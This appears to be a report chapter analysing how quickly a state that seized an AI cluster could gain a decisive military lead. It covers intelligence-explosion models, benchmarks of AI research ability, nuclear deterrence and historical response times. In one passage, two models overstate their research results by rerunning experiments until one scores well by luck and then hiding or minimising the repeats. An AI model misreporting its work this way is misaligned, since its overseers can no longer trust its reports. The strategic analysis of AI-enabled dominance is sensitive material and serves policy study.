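If AI systems did most AI research, each advance might speed up the next, and progress might become very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility, now known as an *intelligence explosion*, in 1965. It could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one before other governments had agreed on a response. Estimates of its speed come from economic models, because no such explosion has happened. Experiments can only measure how much of the research today's AI systems can do.

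### The feedback loop

Much AI research aims to raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If a new method halves the computing needed to reach some level of capability, efficiency has doubled, and the developer can train a more capable model on the chips it already has. That model does more research, which raises efficiency again. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

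*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 analysis by the research organization Forethought, compares the two effects using r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and their research output doubles whenever efficiency does, then in a simple version of the model each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table gives the time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, if the first takes a month.

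| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (Forethought's low estimate) | 2.8 times as long | About 1,500 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 (median estimate) | 11 percent shorter | 6 months |
| 3.6 (high estimate) | 39 percent shorter | 2½ months |

Forethought estimated about a 60 percent chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least for a while. It also estimated that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. It said this second estimate involved a fair amount of guesswork. Across the range of values for r, the model's results run from stagnation to a thousandfold gain in under three months, so governments can't derive a deadline from it.

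AI companies still seem to be short of the point where AI's speedup of AI research would sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On its figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the speedup to sustain itself, those points would have to at least double the developer's research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and progress slows unless the developer adds chips or staff.

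Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, which Forethought calls r, at 1, near Forethought's median. Their result is less explosive than Forethought's because people still do much of the research in today's companies, so a better model raises total research effort less than proportionally. The 9 percent figure is a rough calculation, and they noted that the true value has been rising. They did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

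### The shortage of computing power for experiments

Researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to test it, and these trial runs take up most of a developer's research computing. A captured model could give a host hundreds of thousands of extra AI researchers within days, but no extra chips for their experiments. Running these AI researchers would also use part of the cluster.

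How much this slows research depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. The table illustrates this for a laboratory where labor and computing start out equally important, and research labor then rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same.

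| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (labor fully replaces computing) | 50-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 (labor is useless without more chips) | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not do much more than double the laboratory's output.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labor and computing can replace each other in AI research, based on how much of each leading AI companies used as relative prices changed. Their answer depended on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, labor and computing appear to be good substitutes. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two appear to be complements, and a shortage of chips would hold back even a huge AI workforce. Cunningham and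 colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could learn more by giving its teams random amounts of staff and computing. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

People who expect an explosion argue that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more informative ones, stop failing ones early and skip those whose results they can predict. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But some steps have to happen in order. A larger cluster lets researchers run more experiments at once, but they still have to wait for one round of results before designing the next. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 Epoch AI report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could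 delay an explosion even after AI takes over the research. The host would also eventually have to train the improved model, and a run of the size expected for late 2026 would take about 130 days even on Colossus 2.

### How the supply of chips changes the speed

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion might run with more computing power. The essay responds to a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. From about 2030, the agreement stops developers from improving AI software but lets them keep adding chips. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

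Davidson takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, an estimate that ten times the computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. As a formula,

speed = 5^(log₁₀ k) ≈ k^0.7,

where k is the amount of computing relative to the starting point. A hundred times the computing gives 5 × 5, or 25 times the speed. Ten thousand times gives 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. The last two rows of the table run the same rule downward, as an illustration that goes beyond his essay.

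| Computing power relative to the starting point | Speed | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times (2040 in the scenario) | 625 times | 14 hours |
| 100 times (2033 in the scenario) | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| The same | 1 | 1 year |
| One fifth | About one third | 3 years |
| One tenth | One fifth | 5 years |

The top two rows describe chips that governments would accumulate during a long pause in the 2030s. Their figures don't apply to a host that seized one of today's clusters, because no single site now has a hundred times the computing power of the leading developers, and no pause agreement has barred those developers from using software that their chips could run.

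A host today is more likely to be in the bottom two rows. Suppose its strongest rival has five times as many chips and could complete an explosion in a year. The host would need three years by this rule. If both started on the same day with equally good models, the rival would finish two years ahead. The host could win only if the rival held back for more than two years, the host could disable the rival's clusters, or the captured model was much better than anything the rival had.

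An embargoed host would also slow down relative to others. Within a year, newer sites could leave its cluster with less than a third of the largest site's capacity, and the same rule implies that the host would then work at less than half that site's speed.

The rule rests on one group's estimate and could be wrong in either direction. A developer with too few chips might never reach the point where progress sustains itself. Conversely, Davidson argues that adding enough chips could cause an explosion that a shortage of computing would otherwise have prevented.

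He also warns about unused software. In the scenario, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body forbids the use of any it considers too dangerous. A government that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once, so they would be another stockpile, like the plutonium the consultants of 1946 wanted to keep scarce. *Plan A*, a set of suggestions for further work on the scenario, mentions a version that would mainly limit chips instead of algorithms. A host that broke that agreement would move more slowly because it would have fewer chips to redirect.

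### Tests where the model can see its score

In some experiments, AI models work on a research problem and try to improve an automatic score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight such tasks to test *experimental taste*, the ability to design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The tasks included choosing training data and making models resist harmful prompts.

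The model under test had to describe each experiment to a separate coding agent, which wrote and ran the code on a single H100 and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the same coding agent and limit but got no AI help in designing their experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human standard.

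A model's *compute multiplier* was the chip time an expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier was two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, mostly because of the experts' pay. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

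Better experimental taste can make up for a shortage of chips, because doubling a laboratory's taste increases what it gets from its experiments as much as doubling its computing. If the result held at full scale, a host that had Opus 5.5 design its experiments would get as much from 500,000 chips as the best experts would from more than a million. A rival using the same model would get the same benefit.

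The result may not hold at that scale. For each task, the researcher was given the problem, needed only one chip, and could check a clear score within minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four tasks with an older model, Opus 5.0, without showing it the validation data or how they would score the work. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts weren't tested on this harder version, and with only four tasks the drop might be due to chance.

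The models also progress more slowly when judged only by final score, regardless of chip time, with performance having doubled every 14.6 months. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the published literature, but neither did any of the human solutions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

Models have done well in other tests with a visible score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in a model, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the agents' results.

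Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on automation inside the company, describes a test in which each new Claude model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is and is weak evidence of how much faster a real training run would be.

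Gains of this kind can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of research more than others, which could lead to a growth spurt instead of a lasting explosion. For example, if code already gets half the possible performance from a chip, AI engineers can at most double its speed, however many of them work on it. One doubling could still help a host, since it might let the seized cluster run twice as many agents.

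Some improvements need more than persistent tuning. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, examined a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People developed one of the deepest contributions, a new training method called Muon, which cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems have helped with four recent improvements.

### Tests of invention and open-ended research

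Models have done much worse when they had to invent a method or decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to match SDPO, a training technique that people had recently published and that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

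GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35 percent of SDPO's improvement by a generous measure, but it slowed training. When Epoch AI compared scores after equal amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck, although their notes show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out.

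This dishonesty would be a serious problem for a host with a large cluster. A cluster of 500,000 chips could supply 3,000 chip-hours in about 22 seconds, enough for about 4,000 such attempts a day. If a few attempts succeeded and most of the others were falsely reported as successes, the host's researchers would have to find the real discoveries among thousands of false ones. They could repeat the promising experiments automatically, but that would use more chip time.

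GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Owen and Bye were finishing the work, and the training data for both probably included the SDPO paper. The two models did better but still fell short of the original result, so they had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on AI services, and further credit for chips. They had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

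The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats. They left more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would not have helped.

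Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

The models that failed on questions they had never seen were all older than Opus 5.5, and some capabilities have been doubling within months. A host that seized a cluster in December 2026 might therefore capture a model better at research than any that Kirgis or Epoch AI tested. But the host would be taking a risk by assuming that the model could invent its own successor.

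### Research inside the AI companies

AI developers already use their models in daily research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI raised their output to about four times its normal level. A METR survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times.

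In one Anthropic project, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

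Anthropic also looked at 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's choice 64 percent of the time. But in sessions where the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic concludes that choosing goals is still the main human advantage. It argues that the models' weakness here may not hold progress back for long, since most advances come from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

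A host would capture the model but perhaps not the people who choose the research goals. The productivity gains at Anthropic come from experienced researchers using Claude, who know which problems matter and which results to distrust. A host with a strong AI company of its own could hope for similar gains, but a host without one would have to rely on the model's judgment, which is its weakest research skill.

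The captured model could still help with the labor of building a successor. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Sol worked from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training is one of the stages where a host would otherwise need many skilled people. But a host trying to get ahead would need to build a model better than the one it had captured, not a smaller one like Luna.

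### Forecasts of automated research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That alone would not be an intelligence explosion. In Anthropic's description of full automation, the pace of progress would depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods.

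When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time for experimental taste into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that improvements in taste alone would keep AI research accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call these results naive extrapolations because the results depend on the assumption that large-scale research and the choice of problems will improve as fast as performance on their eight tasks.

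They also applied their result to the threshold calculated by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI ran an entire laboratory, the loop would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself under far fewer of those assumptions, and under none if experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. A host that kept many human researchers because it didn't trust the captured model would therefore be less likely to start an intelligence explosion.

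Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. A major reason for the change was AI's fast progress in mathematics, where a model can often check its own answers. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues recorded were in research where models could not check their answers this way.

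In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

If Patel is right, a cluster seized in 2029 could come with a model able to run most of the host's research. Erdil's median estimate implies that a host might still depend on human researchers in the mid-2030s, but chips would have kept accumulating in the meantime. By Davidson's rule, an explosion that began with ten times today's computing power would need about ten weeks for what would take a year if it began today.

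## Arguments over when a lead becomes decisive

A host with a captured model could break into computer networks within days, but that alone would not win a conflict. Acquisition time ends when the host can change the conflict's outcome, so its length depends on how much the host has to achieve first. Strategists differ widely on how much that is, which accounts for much of their disagreement about speed.

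### Where to put the finishing line

The 1946 consultants set a fairly low threshold for a decisive lead. A country needed enough atomic bombs to have an important influence on a war, and it could still lose with that many.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a much stricter definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into debates about AI. He defined it as a lead large enough for complete world domination. As Wu recounts in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), Bostrom thought the first project to build superintelligence might disable its competitors and make its lead permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the leader gets its way "across all levers of power" and can keep doing so indefinitely.

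The policy researcher Govind Pimpale uses a narrower definition in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, under which a state has a decisive advantage if it can knock out every other country's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of power. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance by wrecking their power grids with a cyberattack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome their nuclear forces too. How soon a lead becomes decisive therefore depends partly on whether the victim has nuclear weapons, since a country without them might be helpless against subnuclear dominance, while a nuclear-armed one could still retaliate.

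None of these thresholds is precise. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers what it would take to leave China "near-totally disempowered", meaning that the Communist Party has lost power or the country is no longer a great power, and notes that there is no discrete threshold.

### The American monopoly of 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the Trinity test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. Those four years are the best available evidence of what a government can do with a large lead in a new weapon.

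Before Hiroshima, American officials did not know when their lead would become decisive. According to National Geographic (2020), they had not planned on two bombs ending the war and expected to need both atomic attacks and an invasion. They did not learn that two bombs could influence a war until they had dropped them.

A war against the Soviet Union would have been much harder. Military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat it, according to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002). The United States had 13 bombs in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, so it had less than half the number it needed when its monopoly ended that year.

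The air force would also have struggled to use the bombs it had. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the military balance of those years, reports that until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one weapon. All the crews together could prepare two a day, so the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack late that year, no crew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

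American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought two. Their own forces would retreat, bomb Soviet cities and industry, and raise a new army for a counterattack. They did not believe the atomic bombing would be enough by itself.

The monopoly did have some political effect. Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan and withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946. He blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948 despite the American bomb, but he let food and coal in from the surrounding Soviet zone and did not seriously interfere with the Western airlift. When the airlift succeeded, he backed down. The chapter attributes this caution partly to fear of an atomic war, though it notes that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought about the bomb during the crisis.

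The United States therefore passed the 1946 standard almost at once but never came close to Bostrom's. But it was sending its army home rather than trying to conquer anyone, and its leaders thought the public would not accept a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. A government that had just seized an international facility might be less restrained.

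Whoever held the lead would also have to guess how long it would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out that the first Soviet atomic test surprised even the Americans who had forecast its timing more or less correctly.

### The case that AI could be decisive quickly

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the possibility that AI takes over AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a model, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If the result was superintelligence, it would speed up every kind of military research. They list "superweapons" it might produce, including sensors that make the oceans transparent, a way to find every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defense that works.

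On this view, even a short head start could matter a great deal, because at ten times today's pace, three months of research would produce what now takes two and a half years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought that a lead of months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion was fast enough, and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

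Miles Brundage, who also used to work at OpenAI, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as regularly happens among AI companies. The comparison with companies is weak because a customer can switch to a better model in minutes, but a country cannot replace its missiles that quickly.

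The argument leaves a gap between doing the research and having the weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues present their superweapons as possibilities and give no timetable for building them. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, treats turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge and lists how to do it as an open research question.

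Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear rival is physically possible but has been too expensive. The attacker would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, prevent it from launching on warning and shoot down any surviving missiles. Radar and laser satellites could detect the submarines, underwater drones could follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the remaining missiles. AI might make such equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

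The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a rival can always afford to overwhelm the defense. The defense would win if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold reduction in its cost, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold reduction.

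His evidence on costs supports a smaller one. At two American rocket companies, research, development and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two to three. Pimpale replies that purchased parts would get cheaper too, because much of their price also pays for engineering and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

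| Fall in costs | Interceptor | Enemy missile | Who can outspend the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $1 million | The side with missiles |
| Two- to threefold, for the leader only | $3–5 million | $1 million | The side with missiles |
| Tenfold, for the leader only | $1 million | $1 million | Neither |
| A hundredfold, for the leader only | $100,000 | $1 million | The side with interceptors |
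| Tenfold, for both sides | $1 million | $100,000 | The side with missiles |

These prices are illustrative, and real ones could start closer together. Even so, in one of the most detailed versions of the fast case, a nuclear rival is not in danger for most of a decade. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation until 2028.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

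James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Brundage, doubts that AI would let anyone escape nuclear retaliation. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. It has kept them despite American superiority in almost everything else. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a much stronger one.

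This protection depends on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined how an attacker might remove it.

Submarines are the hardest target. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors to find them, but the other side could create false signals by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick that concludes missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

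Mobile launchers are more exposed, since AI is good at searching satellite images. But their owners can hide them under netting, build decoys or drive them faster, none of which takes advanced AI. A missile defense would have less than 30 minutes to tell warheads from decoys, with both traveling at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy puts the cost of a possible American system at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

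An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks AI would most plausibly help through cyberattacks on the command networks. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed instructions in case the country is destroyed. Fearon adds that disabling a network would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

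A simple calculation shows how accurate a disarming strike would have to be. If a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all of them is

0.99^110 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. It would need a 99.9 percent chance against each target to raise the total to 90 percent. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker could not rehearse the strike either, so it would have to trust an AI's estimate of the odds.

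Supporters of the fast case reply that an attacker with some missile defense doesn't need to destroy every enemy weapon. They add that American policy has long aimed at *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A reckless government might therefore act on a lead that a cautious one would consider useless.

*The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that precise conventional weapons and better surveillance are already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, so AI would add to an existing trend. The American navy had a temporary opening of this kind from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But it never came close to being able to destroy them all.

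Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that the outcome depends on whether the attacker progresses faster than the defender adapts. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries usually take a very long time to modify their strategic defense systems. Faster research could find new weaknesses before anyone had repaired the old ones. But the paper also notes that the United States has developed weapons it never deployed, which don't share the weaknesses of its current ones, and argues that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate.

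Deterrence limits what the host of a seized cluster can gain from the AI, but if the host has nuclear weapons, deterrence also makes other governments more hesitant to bomb the cluster.

### Factories, armies and habits

An AI could design an excellent drone within hours, but the host would still have to set up factories, get parts, train soldiers and decide how to use the drones. Fearon therefore expects the biggest military gains to go to whichever country best reorganizes its defense industry, a task that depends more on its government than on its AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both Fearon and the defense analyst Paul Scharre for the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

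Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a general form of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people and organizations take that long to adapt their work to new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A nuclear attack is an extreme example of such danger. Winter-Levy says armed forces would need time to test a new system and rewrite their plans even if the technology arrived overnight.

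The slow growth of the American nuclear stockpile after 1945 supports this view, though that was a peacetime program. Brundage agrees that procurement rules and caution slow governments down, but he expects competition to make such delays intolerable.

Slow production also matters much less for software. A host could use a new cyberattack, or a better program for searching the satellite images it already had, as soon as it worked. Rivals might not notice a breakthrough in image analysis. They would be far more likely to notice thousands of new satellites, interceptors or underwater drones, and would have years to respond while the host built them. A host under embargo might not be able to get the parts for this hardware.

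Delays in adoption can also hurt the defender. Netting and decoys are quick to deploy, but replacing a fleet of submarines takes many years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would only buy a country time to build more resilient forces, which it could not do fast enough without comparable AI.

### Head starts and sole possession

The host's advantage also depends on what everyone else has. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's AI but not against rivals whose systems are only slightly behind. For example, if AI cut the missile and interceptor prices above by 90% for both sides, an interceptor would still cost ten times as much as a missile, so deterrence would not change.

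If several countries hold the same model weights and have similar clusters, a host that seizes one gains a lead that lasts only until the others put theirs to the same use. A three-week lead is small today, but if AI research ran ten times as fast, it would equal about seven months of progress at the present pace. Shared weights therefore protect the other partners best before research speeds up, and they protect only partners with enough chips to use them.

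The host's lead would be far longer if the seized site held the only copy of the best model, perhaps because the partners had trained it there together. The others would have to rely on weaker models while they trained a replacement, which could take from about six months to 15 months, judging by xAI and Meta. Any plan that keeps the only copy of the best weights in one country therefore greatly increases what that country could gain by seizing them.

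Some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived, according to Rendall and colleagues. Wu says that blocking a rival usually takes less time than dominating one, so the others could stop the host without fully catching up. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that countries could restore their deterrents with the same technologies that threaten them, though it is not yet clear how.

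Other governments may not know how far behind they are. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers will recognize the critical level of AI before someone reaches it. These governments would see the soldiers at the data center but might not be able to tell whether the model inside was weeks or years from giving a decisive advantage.

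The table gives the shortest and longest times that the evidence and both sides of the debate suggest for each finishing line. "Measured" means someone observed the result, "calculated" means it follows from measured figures, and "guess" means it rests on judgment.

| Finishing line | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Enough atomic bombs to influence a war | About 3 months, if two are enough and the host seizes a running reactor (calculated) | More than 4 years, if it takes 400 (measured for the United States in peacetime) |
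| Breaking into a company network | 5 to 43 hours (measured in a simulation with no active defenders) | Unknown against alert defenders (not measured) |
| Disabling a rival's essential networks | Days (guess) | Possible only briefly (guess, from Fearon's view of military networks) |
| Subnuclear dominance | About a year after AI takes over AI research (guess, from Hendrycks and colleagues' tenfold speedup) | Years, while factories and armies adapt (guess) |
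| Disarming a nuclear-armed rival | Months in an intelligence explosion (guess, Aschenbrenner); mid-2030s (guess, Pimpale) | More than 20 years (guess, from Stefanick's view of submarines) |
| Lasting world domination | Months after superintelligence (guess) | Never, while rivals can retaliate (guess); not achieved in 4 years of atomic monopoly (measured) |

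## The record of how fast states respond

Foreign governments knew within hours that Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but they learned only five years later that Iraq had begun a crash program that month to build a nuclear bomb.

Other states would notice an open seizure quickly, so most of their response time would go to deciding what to do and acting. Secret cheating would also take time to detect. A host could keep the international staff at work, run forbidden jobs on part of a shared cluster and hope that nobody examined the operating records.

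A host might also take over a cluster without sending soldiers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that a data center operates under local law, and that the local government may have the power to make a company hand over data or change its operations. Partners would probably hear of such an order quickly, but they could then spend weeks arguing over whether it was a seizure or a legal dispute.

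Governments can also give up some of their ability to notice a seizure. Until July 2026, the United States attached security and reporting conditions to the AI chips it let the United Arab Emirates buy. It then lifted the restrictions, which left it with less visibility into Emirati data centers and less legal authority over them, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

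### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The United Nations Security Council condemned the invasion that day and imposed a trade embargo on August 6. American forces began arriving in Saudi Arabia the same week to defend it, before anyone had decided to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

That decision took months. President George H. W. Bush announced on November 8 that he was sending enough additional troops for an attack. The Security Council authorized force on November 29 and gave Iraq until January 15 to leave. The US Congress approved the use of force on January 12. The bombing began on January 17, 168 days after the invasion. Coalition ground troops attacked on February 24 and had recovered Kuwait by February 28, 210 days after the invasion.

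The United States was moving more than 500,000 troops to the region while diplomats negotiated, so the dates don't cleanly separate the time spent deciding from the time spent acting. But bombing alone could have started much sooner. American air force planners had outlined a six-day air campaign by mid-August. Most of the delay came from building a coalition, giving the embargo a chance to work and assembling an army for the ground war.

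xAI also took 168 days to get from its first 100,000 working chips to the launch of Grok 3. A host with an equally good AI company and an empty cluster of that size could have had a model near the frontier on the day the bombing began, or earlier with a larger cluster.

### Osirak and Iran

France agreed in the mid-1970s to sell Iraq the Osirak research reactor, and Israel followed the project from the start. The Israeli cabinet approved an attack in October 1980. The government postponed the raid at least once, and the aircraft took off on June 7, 1981, more than seven months after the approval. They reached the reactor in under two hours and bombed it in about two minutes.

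Israel wanted to strike Iraq's reactor before it started up, since bombing it afterward could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. That deadline came long before Iraq could have made a bomb. States responding to the seizure of an AI cluster would face a similarly early deadline if the host meant to copy the weights to another site.

Israel also spent years deciding whether to attack Iran, which had been openly enriching uranium to 60 percent since April 2021. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has said he ordered preparations for an attack in November 2024 and originally meant to launch it by the end of April 2025. Israel attacked on June 13.

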